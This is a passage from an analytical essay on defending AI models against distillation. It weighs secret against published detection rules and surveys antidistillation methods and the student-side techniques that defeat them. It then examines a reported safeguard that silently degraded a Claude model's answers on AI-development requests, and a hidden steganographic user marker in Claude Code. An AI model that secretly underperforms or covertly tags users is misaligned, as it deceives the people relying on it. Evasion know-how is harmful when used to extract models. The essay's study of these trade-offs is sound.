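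A short argument shows when the price must be positive. Let *E* be the share of people whose result changes because they guessed wrong, and let *e* be the published rule's error rate. Each person has only two possible results, one right and one wrong. If the published rule was right about someone in *E*, secrecy creates an error, and if it was wrong, secrecy removes one. The published rule was wrong about at most *e* of the population, so secrecy removes at most *e* errors and creates at least *E* − *e*:

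price of opacity ≥ *E* − 2*e*

If the published rule errs for 2 per cent of accounts and secrecy changes the result for 5 per cent, secrecy adds at least one percentage point of error. For a single threshold and a bell-shaped population, Ghalme and colleagues give conditions under which secrecy raises the error if and only if it changes the result for more than twice the share of accounts that the published rule gets wrong.

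The comparison is a little unfair to secrecy, because it tests secrecy with a rule suited to people who know it. A provider that planned to keep its limit secret would have chosen 600, not 400. The measure also gives a missed extractor and a wrongly flagged customer equal weight. But secrecy may be worse in practice than in the model, because extractors can learn more about the rule than honest customers can. An extractor with thousands of accounts can compare what happens to them and make a good guess at the rule, while a small firm with one account may learn nothing until the provider flags it.

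### Catches, wrong flags and time

A provider could weigh these effects with four numbers. In an invented example, it has 100 extractors and 1,000 honest users. Publishing the defence would help some extractors escape it, but honest users would also learn what to avoid.

| | Hidden rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors caught | 80 | 50 |
| Honest users flagged | 40 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 1% |
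| Precision | 67% | 83% |

Precision is the share of flagged users who are extractors. Publishing the defence raises it from 80 out of 120 to 50 out of 60, even though the provider catches fewer extractors. The choice between secrecy and publication depends, however, on the numbers in the first two rows. With publication, the provider catches 30 fewer extractors and wrongly flags 30 fewer honest users, so secrecy is better only if missing an extractor does more harm than flagging an honest user.

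That comparison depends on the number of honest users. With 100,000 of them and the same rates, a published defence would still catch 30 fewer extractors but would wrongly flag 3,000 fewer honest users. The two effects would balance only if missing one extractor were as bad as wrongly flagging 100 honest users. The harm from each error also varies. A wrong flag may mean one refused answer or the loss of a service that a company's product depends on, and an extractor may take a few hundred answers or several million.

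The answer also depends on how long the secret lasts. If the rule has a 25 per cent chance of exposure each month, it lasts four months on average:

average life = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 months

The chance that it is still secret is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, after four months and about 3 per cent after a year.

Extractors may discover a secret rule while most customers remain unaware of it. The provider then has the worst result in each row of the table, catching only 50 extractors and still flagging 40 honest users. Suppose the provider keeps the rule for a year, with 100 extractors and 1,000 honest users every month. On average the rule stays secret from extractors for about 3.9 of the 12 months, so secrecy catches about 116 more extractors. But it also adds 30 wrong flags every month, or 360 over the year. Secrecy is now worthwhile only if missing an extractor is at least about three times as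 bad as flagging an honest user.

A provider that noticed the exposure at once could publish the rule and stop the extra wrong flags, but it may not notice. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison of computer security with physical security, arguing that people know when someone has stolen a chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. If extractors work out a detection rule, the provider sees fewer detections, just as it would if extraction had fallen.

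The 25 per cent is not an estimate for any real detector. The rate will depend on how visibly the provider responds, how many of its staff know the rule, and where the rule is kept. A rule is hard to keep secret in software on a customer's own computer. For example, a hidden marker in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not stay secret. A provider could estimate the rate for its own detectors by recording how soon extractors change their behaviour after it introduces a rule.

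### Defences that alter outputs

Researchers have published more experiments on altering a model's outputs than on detecting extractors. Altering outputs for this purpose, usually called antidistillation, aims to give users reasoning that they can still follow but that makes poor training material. Antidistillation experiments vary how much the attacker adapts, which helps show whether the attacker's knowledge of the defence would matter, but they do not compare the same defence kept secret and published.

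Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced the best-known method. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes those probabilities so that the teacher still favours sensible tokens but leans towards ones that would harm a student trained on them:

score of a token = (teacher's log-probability ÷ temperature) + λ × estimated harm to a student

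Temperature controls how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider does not know which student an extractor will train, so it estimates the harm with a smaller model of its own, called a proxy. It keeps two copies of the proxy, one adjusted slightly to make it worse at the task. A token gets a higher score if the adjusted copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. This shortcut avoids a separate training calculation for every possible token.

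Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a student of similar size from a different family. They tested them on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. In one comparison, the teacher still answered 70 per cent of problems correctly while the student became worse than it had been before distillation. When the researchers only raised the temperature, making the teacher's writing more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 per cent before the student's performance fell as far. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report a milder setting, in which a 20 per cent drop in teacher accuracy produced a drop of about 40 per cent in the student's.

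The student in the original tests was passive, training on every piece of reasoning as it came. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive student in *The Distillation Game*. They treat distillation as a game in which the teacher may change its outputs only slightly, and the student may give some outputs more weight than others. If an output has value *v* to the student, the student's best reply is to multiply that output's weight by e^(ηv), where η sets how selective the student is. The teacher's best reply is to multiply the output's probability by e^(−λv), which antidistillation sampling approximates.

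In the experiment, the adaptive student estimated *v* from its own progress on a set of practice problems, without querying the teacher again or rewriting anything. Allouah and colleagues also tested Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy, which reduces the weight of outputs that only the teacher would have produced. The table shows their results as percentages of problems answered correctly.

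| Problems and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH, no defence | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 percentage points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly the same as the teacher's own loss. It also almost tripled the time the teacher needed to write its answers, while Product-of-Experts added 64 per cent. Keeping the method secret would not have helped, because the adaptive student needed only the teacher's outputs and some way to measure its own progress. Allouah and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since a real extractor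 could also ask new questions or edit the answers.

Ordinary further training can have the same effect, again without the attacker doing anything aimed at the defence. Javaheri and colleagues let students continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, as many developers do. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original level. The defence had hurt the students right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student trained on undefended reasoning. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and no company could sell a model that had lost 86 per cent of its accuracy.

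The same team also tested the summaries that companies show in place of full reasoning, using summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, the two models where they could make the comparison, a student model trained on material derived from the summaries did about as well, after reinforcement learning, as one trained on the full reasoning. OpenAI's own student study also found that reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of exact reasoning. Both results have limits. Javaheri and colleagues used students of at most 3 billion parameters and tested only mathematics, so the effect on a leading laboratory's models could be smaller.

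Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher model's reasoning after it finishes. In the simplest version, they prompt a language model to make the reasoning less useful for training a student model while keeping the correct answer. The method can also add a watermark, a statistical signature that later shows up in a student trained on the text. According to figures quoted by Allouah and colleagues, rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent and cut the student's from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent.

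Those results are far better than any for antidistillation sampling. But when Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten training data that Ma and colleagues had released, they found that the median piece of reasoning had shrunk from 240 words to two. Nearly 72 per cent of the rewrites had five words or fewer. The defence had removed most of the reasoning, leaving little for a student to learn from or a user to read.

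*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) mentions that Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to undo the changes with a program that paraphrases sentences. They did not test a student model that gives more weight to the most useful outputs, but their defence might well withstand one, because reweighting cannot restore missing text. For the same reason, the defence might still work after its method is published, much as a cipher does. In that respect, it differs little from hiding the reasoning entirely.

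*Antidistillation is Cheap* presents a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning. A stronger paraphrasing program, which replaces words and reorders sentences across whole paragraphs, failed to repair the damage. In a second test, a modern language model rewrote the text, assuming the attacker did not know which styles the defence used. A provider would keep this kind of information secret. Repeating the test with an attacker who knew the styles would directly measure how much secrecy strengthens the defence.

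Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, make concealment part of the defence's design. They argue that an attacker who can see the damage can filter it out or ask the question again. Antidistillation sampling often leaves obvious damage. In their tests on MATH, at a fairly strong setting, almost 60 per cent of its outputs were badly repetitive, compared with 1 per cent of undefended ones. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning for an English question switches to another language.

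Hartman and colleagues' alternative, TARS, deletes a limited number of sentences from finished reasoning. It looks for "thought anchors", the sentences that the model's later steps draw on most. It deletes plans, self-checks and expressions of doubt first, and keeps the statement of the problem and the final answer, so the teacher's answers do not change. On MATH, ten deletions shortened the reasoning by about 22 per cent.

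TARS was only partly harder to detect than antidistillation sampling. It changed the vocabulary of the text less, scoring 0.126 against 0.396 on a measure where 0 means no change. But when a separate language model was used to measure predictability, the TARS text was 46 per cent more surprising than the original, compared with only 7 per cent for antidistillation sampling. The two scored almost equally on an automated rating of coherence and fluency. An attacker who checked how predictable the text was might therefore spot TARS more easily.

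The team also offers a mathematical guarantee, which limits the statistical difference between edited and unedited text to

*k* × *m* × log(1/γ)

where *k* is the number of separate deletions, *m* is how many earlier tokens the model takes into account, and γ is the smallest probability it gives to any token. The proof counts the tokens that a deletion could affect, at most *m* for each one. With ten deletions in a text of about 1,000 remaining tokens, the count exceeds the length of the text unless *m* is below about 100, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Real language models take thousands of earlier tokens into account.

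Hartman and colleagues' tests against attackers are more informative. The attacker asked each question four times and kept one answer. In one of the two tests, the attacker knew in general terms how the defence worked and chose answers using a rule suited to the damage that defence typically does. A student model trained on TARS outputs scored 11.9 per cent without either attack, 11.9 per cent after one and 9.0 per cent after the other. With antidistillation sampling, the two attacks raised the student's score from 7.9 per cent to 11.0 and 10.5 per cent.

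TARS survived these attacks, but when each defence faced its more damaging attack, the student scored slightly lower under antidistillation sampling than under TARS. Each result also comes from a single training run. The team did not test TARS against a student that reweights its data or continues with reinforcement learning, the two changes that defeated antidistillation sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, TARS did not lower the students' accuracy. An honest user who reads the reasoning to check an answer would also not know that the missing sentences included the model's doubts and self-checks.

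### What outsiders can improve

The history of antidistillation sampling is evidence against the premise that outsiders have nothing to add. Savani and colleagues published their method in April 2025, and in just over a year other researchers had shown that its main test overstated its effectiveness. Ma and colleagues released their rewritten data, which let Allouah and colleagues discover the two-word reasoning that could not be seen in the accuracy figures. A company that deployed either defence in secret might have continued to believe the original figures.

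Outside research can also help attackers. Javaheri and colleagues reduced that risk by reporting their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which approved publication. The researchers believe attackers already knew many of the results. Only the attackers could confirm this, but if it is true, publication mainly informed defenders and customers.

The case for secrecy is stronger for detectors that look for coordinated accounts than for altered outputs. Javaheri and colleagues distinguish response-level defences, which act on a single answer, from batch-level defences, which compare many related requests. They expect response-level defences to keep failing, because an answer that is useful to an honest researcher is also useful to an extractor. A batch-level defence could use evidence that no single request contains. One response reveals little about the detection rule, but extractors could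 use a published threshold to work out how thinly to spread their requests. Outsiders also have less to offer on these detectors, because they would need the provider's traffic records to propose a better rule, and a list of thresholds would not supply them.

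## Safeguards that users cannot see

A provider can keep a detection threshold secret and still tell customers when it has acted against them. For example, a bank can decline a card payment without explaining which pattern looked like fraud, but the customer knows that the payment failed and can call the bank. If an AI provider instead gives a weaker answer without saying so, the customer assumes it is the best the model can produce and relies on it.

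A good security reason for keeping the workings of a defence confidential does not automatically justify hiding from users that it has acted on them. Hiding this can amount to deception, which leaves users with a false belief rather than just without some information. This distinction became relevant in June 2026, when Anthropic announced an invisible safeguard for a new model, dropped it the next day and then explained why it had chosen that safeguard.

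### The original policy for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but has extra safeguards for general release. Users could see three of these safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a request seemed to involve one of these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and Anthropic told the user.

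A fourth safeguard, invisible to users, covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage about this safeguard, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes the original in full.

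Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the instructions that reach the model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal state while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, which produces a slightly different version with little computation. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

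Anthropic disclosed the policy in the original card, where it also ruled out a switch to another model, but it hid each use of the policy. Press accounts disagree about what the policy was. Contrary to the card, Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes researchers who found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* gives a similar account.

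Accounts also differ on the share of use affected. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter review of the card, estimates that Fable's safeguards act on about 5 per cent of ordinary queries. This is close to Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. The launch figure counts sessions and covers the visible safeguards, so it is compatible with an estimate that the invisible safeguard affects 0.03 per cent of traffic.

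The safeguard's target is a third point of confusion. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes the target as people trying to train competing models, while Mint reports Anthropic's stated concern that foreign adversaries might get ahead of the United States in chips and language models. Neither is the same as distillation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists distillation and frontier AI development as separate triggers, both in the original and in the June revision. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a training pipeline is not necessarily training anything on Claude's answers. The invisible safeguard was therefore not, strictly speaking, a defence against model extraction, although Anthropic's reasons for hiding it would apply equally well to such a defence.

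If the 0.03 per cent of traffic refers to requests, the safeguard would weaken about 300 answers in every million. Even if all of those requests were legitimate, the false positive rate across all users would be only about 0.03 per cent, but it could be much higher among the people most likely to trigger the safeguard. Suppose that one request in a hundred is about training AI models, and that all 300 weakened answers fall in that group. The safeguard would then affect 300 of 10,000 such requests, or 3 per cent. Anthropic gave no estimate of the safeguard's precision, so an outsider could not tell how many of the 300 requests came from competitors.

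### Anthropic's case for invisibility

Anthropic explained its reasoning when it reversed the policy, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The argument has four steps:

1. Users can probe a visible safeguard, because each notice tells them whether they have triggered it.
2. A visible safeguard must therefore withstand deliberate evasion, which takes longer to build and means flagging more legitimate requests.
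3. An invisible safeguard is harder to probe, so it can be narrower and have very few false positives.
4. Having fewer false positives is worth more to users than knowing when the safeguard has acted.

Anthropic stated the first three. The fourth is implicit in its original choice, and is the one the company gave up when it called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

Good evidence supports the first step. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusts its prompts according to whether a classifier flags them, and it has worked against Anthropic's classifiers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that an automated attack gets much less information when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

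A capable laboratory may still detect silent safeguards, however. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one reader predicted that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another replied that people who had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare them with. Neither offered a test. The reply is persuasive on the day a model is released, but experienced engineers can also judge a technical answer on its merits. Students who ask the same question often cannot, so the safeguards may deceive them more reliably than the laboratories they were meant for.

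To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to frontier development. Competitors' requests naturally score 80 or more, but competitors who can see each flag learn to reword their requests and lower the score by up to 20 points. A visible safeguard then needs a threshold of 60 to catch them, so it also catches legitimate requests that score between 60 and 80. If competitors never learn which requests triggered the safeguard, the provider can keep the threshold at 80. The published threshold in Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification had to be lower for the same reason.

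The third step depends on how well the classifier can separate the two groups. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a personal blog post, observes that the code for a pretraining pipeline looks much the same whether a company is building a frontier system or a small model for its own product. A classifier that reads the code may be unable to tell how many chips will run it. Hiding the safeguard can remove the safety margin between 60 and 80 in the example, but it doesn't help a university researcher whose request already scores 85.

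Anthropic's own choices are also hard to reconcile with the argument. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic would not use silence against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where successful evasion would presumably do more harm. One possible answer is that a silent failure can endanger honest users. A hospital that asked for a security check of its software and received a deliberately poor one might believe the software was safe. But Anthropic also chose a visible safeguard for distillation, where the wish to frustrate well-organised Chinese laboratories was just as strong.

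Some of the false positives came from a hurried launch rather than from making the safeguard visible. Anthropic wrote in the revised card that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would improve precision afterwards. Anthropic therefore had a third option, which was to launch Fable later with a better-tested visible classifier. That would have delayed the release without depriving users of accurate information.

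The fourth step compares the number of errors but leaves out the harm from each one. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 3,000 requests, and researchers spend ten minutes redoing each one with another model, or 500 hours in total. An invisible safeguard that wrongly flags only 300 requests does more damage if researchers spend four hours on bad advice each time, or 1,200 hours in total. In this example, the invisible safeguard wastes less time overall only if each of its errors wastes less than 100 minutes.

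That sum still leaves out the effect on users whose queries never trigger the safeguard. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts Anthropic's figure of 0.03 per cent but argues that doubt would spread much further. If users worried about sabotage in 3 per cent of queries, and in 10 or even 50 per cent of organisations, the result would be worse than an open downgrade in 0.3 per cent of cases. These percentages are illustrative, but some evidence of the effect appeared within a day. The essay on silent safeguards describes conversations with many AI safety researchers. Almost none of them could work out whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5.

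### Errors that nobody can report

The critics made two objections, and the reversal answered only one. The first was that users cannot correct hidden errors. Anthropic's earlier safeguards often flagged harmless requests, but users noticed and complained, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits those complaints with much of the improvement since. With a silent safeguard, the complaints would stop even if the mistakes continued. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard over time, and users would have had no good way to tell this from an ordinary decline in the model's performance.

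Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, made a similar objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. Anthropic adopted that approach soon afterwards.

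*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* offers the partial defence that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain subjects, usually without telling users how this affects a given answer, so every model has hidden limits. That is true, but ordinary training gives every customer the same model, so customers can discover its limits together by comparing notes. Under Anthropic's original policy, two customers could choose Fable 5 and receive different levels of effort because a classifier had judged one of them to be a likely competitor. Customers who compared notes would have found that the model worked well for some of them and badly for others, with no explanation.

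Anthropic's launch post listed only the three visible safeguards and promised that users would be informed whenever a fallback occurred, as the essay on silent safeguards points out. The fourth safeguard appeared only on page 13 of the system card. Customers who had read the card knew that any answer about training models might be deliberately weak. Those who had read only the launch post had good reason to believe, wrongly, that Anthropic would announce any intervention, so its silence toward them came close to plain deception.

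Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the policy. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. A provider that kept the whole policy secret would have avoided the criticism, at least until an employee or researcher exposed it.

### A competitor's interest in who gets help

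The second objection was about who makes the decision, since Anthropic competes with many of the people whose work the safeguard would have weakened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several versions of this complaint. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, pointed out that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy supported the view that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

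Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. His complaint goes further than Anthropic's stated policy, which covered frontier language models and not medical research. But without notices, a medical researcher could not have confirmed that the classifier's behaviour matched the policy.

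In the card, Anthropic gave safety as its reason, saying it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It also noted that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. The consumer terms are broad enough to count training any machine-learning model as competition. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger, but safety and commercial interest would both have led it to the same action, so its behaviour does not show which mattered more.

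The review in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* regards both motives as legitimate and argues that a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its product against it. That argument justifies refusing a request, but not accepting it and then deliberately doing poor work. Will Brown, of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect, objected even to the refusal. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he summed up Anthropic's message as "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." Visible fallback does not answer his complaint, because Anthropic still decides whose research gets the better model.

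### The reversal and its unknown cost

Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic revised the system card the next day. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, users see which model answered. Developers who use the API get a refusal that states the general reason, unless they have set up another model to take over.

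According to the revised card, the invisible version changed the model's capabilities while the model was running, and early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. Anthropic says it fixed this before the launch. The failures suggest that it is difficult to weaken a model in one subject without disturbing the rest of its work, and users would have been relying on Anthropic to get this right without any reports from them.

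Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives, at least until it had improved the classifiers. It did not publish a rate for either version, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the reversal cost. Several incidents look like evidence but are hard to use:

- Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on the Wednesday and triggered a downgrade. The question had nothing to do with frontier development, and the model answered it normally the next day.
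- A reader of the essay on silent safeguards was downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This may well have been a false positive of the new kind, but it is a single case.
- In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company reported that a later classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. That classifier appears to concern cybersecurity.
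- On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical coding tasks, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials ended on Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, which also affects how outsiders can interpret its benchmark scores. Anthropic did not break the figure down by safeguard.

The reader who was checking the paper also said that the answer from Opus 4.8 was so good that, without the notice, they would never have known about the downgrade. The error therefore did little harm. But the remark also confirms that users may be unable to detect a weaker answer by its quality, so silence would have hidden the mistake.

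Anthropic could show how often each version of the classifier wrongly flags legitimate requests by running both on the same sample of such requests and publishing the two false positive rates. A competitor would learn almost nothing from those rates about which requests the classifier flags.

The change only partly satisfied the critics. Lambert praised its speed and agreed that it addressed a key concern, but did not think it fully restored trust. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

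### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Less than three weeks later, users discovered a second hidden measure, and this one Anthropic had aimed directly at distillation. It was in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to the French technology site Clubic (2026), a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 found code that secretly marked some requests while examining the program on 30 June to restore a disabled feature. A second researcher, known as Thereallo, independently confirmed the finding the same day.

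The marker relied on steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. At the start of each session, Claude Code sends the model a line that gives the current date. If the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters, depending on whether the customer's connection went through a known Chinese address, a Chinese AI laboratory, or both. With two date formats and four possible apostrophes, a line that looked routine to the user could place a request in one of eight groups.

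The check ran only when a customer sent Claude Code's traffic through a third-party address, or proxy, instead of directly to Anthropic. The program contained a list of addresses to look for, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and several unofficial resellers. Anthropic encoded the list so that a simple search of the program's text would not find it, and left the feature out of the release notes.

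The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the marker an experiment, begun in March, to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker, and he promised to remove it in the next day's release.

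The marker reached customers in a version released on 2 April, 89 days before it was publicly exposed. Extractors may have found it sooner without saying so. LegitMichel777 thought skilled attackers could easily avoid it, and Shihipar's account gives no figures for what it caught. If Anthropic already had better protections by the end of June, it was keeping the marker secret from its customers for very little benefit.

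Clubic argues that the marker mainly penalised legitimate developers with good reasons to use a proxy. The site gives no numbers, and its own description of the marker suggests a narrower effect. The marker affected people whose computers were set to Chinese time or whose traffic went through a listed address. A developer in London whose employer routed traffic through an ordinary company server would have been unaffected.

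Many of those people were probably breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but many buyers of resold access are not trying to extract a model. The marker would therefore have had poor precision as evidence of distillation, though it may have been quite good evidence of unauthorised resale. The harm to a marked user also depends on what Anthropic did with the information, which Shihipar's explanation leaves unclear. A mark that only prompted a closer look at an account is much less serious than one that led to a ban.

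LegitMichel777 objected mainly to the secrecy and called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust". Claude Code can read files and run commands on a customer's machine, so customers have to trust it more than a website. Anthropic could have respected that trust without revealing the signals by including a sentence in the release notes saying that the program reports some details of users' connections to help detect resale. Extractors would have learned that a check existed, but they would still have had to find it.

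### Where confidentiality becomes deception

Hidden measures are common outside AI, and people accept some of them readily. The table lists answers to the same questions for several examples. "Honest" means not doing what the measure is designed to stop.

| Measure | Is its existence public? | Does the affected person learn that it has acted? | Can it mislead an honest person? |
|---|---|---|---|
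| Visible fallback with a secret classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fable 5's original safeguard | Yes, in the system card | No | Yes, about the quality of an answer |
| Claude Code marker | Not until 30 June | No | Yes, about what the program sends |
| Spam filter with a junk folder | Yes | The recipient can check; the sender often can't | Yes, the sender |
| Shadow ban | Sometimes | No | Yes, about who can see a post |
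| Decoy account | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Announced watermark on all outputs | Yes | It applies to everyone | No |

Fable 5's original safeguard resembled a spam filter that deletes messages without a trace, because nobody outside Anthropic could look for its mistakes. Such a filter would be harder to defend than an ordinary one, which moves messages to a junk folder. Honest senders often wrongly assume that those messages have arrived, but most people tolerate this because the filter serves the recipient, who can open the folder and recover them. The safeguard also misled Anthropic's own customer, whereas a spam filter misleads a stranger on the customer's behalf.

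A shadow ban is a closer match. The platform hides a user's posts from everyone except that user. The justification is the same as the first step of Anthropic's, since a spammer who sees a ban will open a new account. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* made the comparison and argued that such measures barely slow serious offenders, while ordinary people lack the skill and resources to find out what has happened to them. The reader offered no data, but extraction networks do have more of the skill and resources needed to detect such measures than small customers have.

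Decoy accounts show that deception can sometimes be acceptable. A company's security team creates an account that no employee has any reason to use, and treats any attempt to log in as a sign of an intruder. This is acceptable because almost everyone who encounters the account is already somewhere they should not be. A decoy aimed at extractors would also need to reach almost no legitimate customers. If a provider put false information into its answers to suspected extractors, every customer it wrongly suspected would receive that information and might rely on it.

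A watermark is usually confidential without being deceptive. A provider can announce that all its outputs carry a statistical signature and keep the pattern secret. Nobody is misled, and because the answers are as useful as before, a wrongly suspected customer loses nothing. This changes if the signature also records facts about the individual user, as the marker in Claude Code did, because a general announcement about watermarks would not lead anyone to expect that.

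The same argument applies to defences that make a model's reasoning less useful for training. A provider that edits the reasoning for everyone, and labels it as edited, is keeping its method confidential. If it edits the reasoning only for suspected extractors and presents the result as complete, it repeats the original Fable 5 policy. TARS would be especially misleading if used this way, because an engineer wrongly flagged as an extractor might skip a check that the deleted expressions of doubt would have prompted.

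## What wrong flags cost users

Anthropic claims that its extraction classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Most of the requests it flags could still be legitimate, because honest customers send almost all the traffic and even a small share of their requests can outnumber the extraction attempts that the classifier catches.

### How rare errors add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.05 per cent, or 5,000, are extraction. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the extraction and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

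correct flags = 5,000 × 0.9 = 4,500

wrong flags = 9,995,000 × 0.001 = 9,995

precision = 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 9,995) ≈ 31%

More than two in three flags would be on honest users' requests. To raise precision to 90 per cent while catching as much extraction, the provider would have to cut wrong flags to 500 a day, a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent. Precision would also fall if the defence drove extractors away. If they made only a tenth as many attempts, the classifier would flag 450 requests correctly and still about 10,000 wrongly, a precision of 4 per cent. A real provider's precision could be much higher or lower than in this example, because it depends on how much of the traffic is extraction.

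For one honest customer who sends 1,000 requests, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every request. In practice, a customer's requests resemble each other. A developer may send one prompt template thousands of times, and a classifier that misjudges it once will probably misjudge it again. If the same number of wrong flags all fell on 1 per cent of customers, each with average traffic, those customers would have one request in ten blocked and a 65 per cent chance of a flag within their first ten requests.

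Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, shows how such a cluster can arise. Common triggers for the extraction filter include a template with a section for the model's thinking and a data field named "reasoning". The wording may be in a developer's standing instructions to the model or in a software tool's description, where the person typing the question never sees it.

The guide warns that harmless work can trigger the filters for cybersecurity, biology and frontier model development, but has no such warning for reasoning extraction. A developer who asks to see Claude's reasoning to check an answer has, after all, made the kind of request that Anthropic built the filter to stop. If Anthropic treats that flag as correct, the developer's difficulty does not count towards the published error rate.

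The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes an extreme case of clustering. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched him from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he typed only "hello!". The account does not establish which filter was responsible, though his field makes the biology filter likelier than the extraction filter. In either case, an average over all customers would barely reflect his experience.

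### From a blocked request to a lost account

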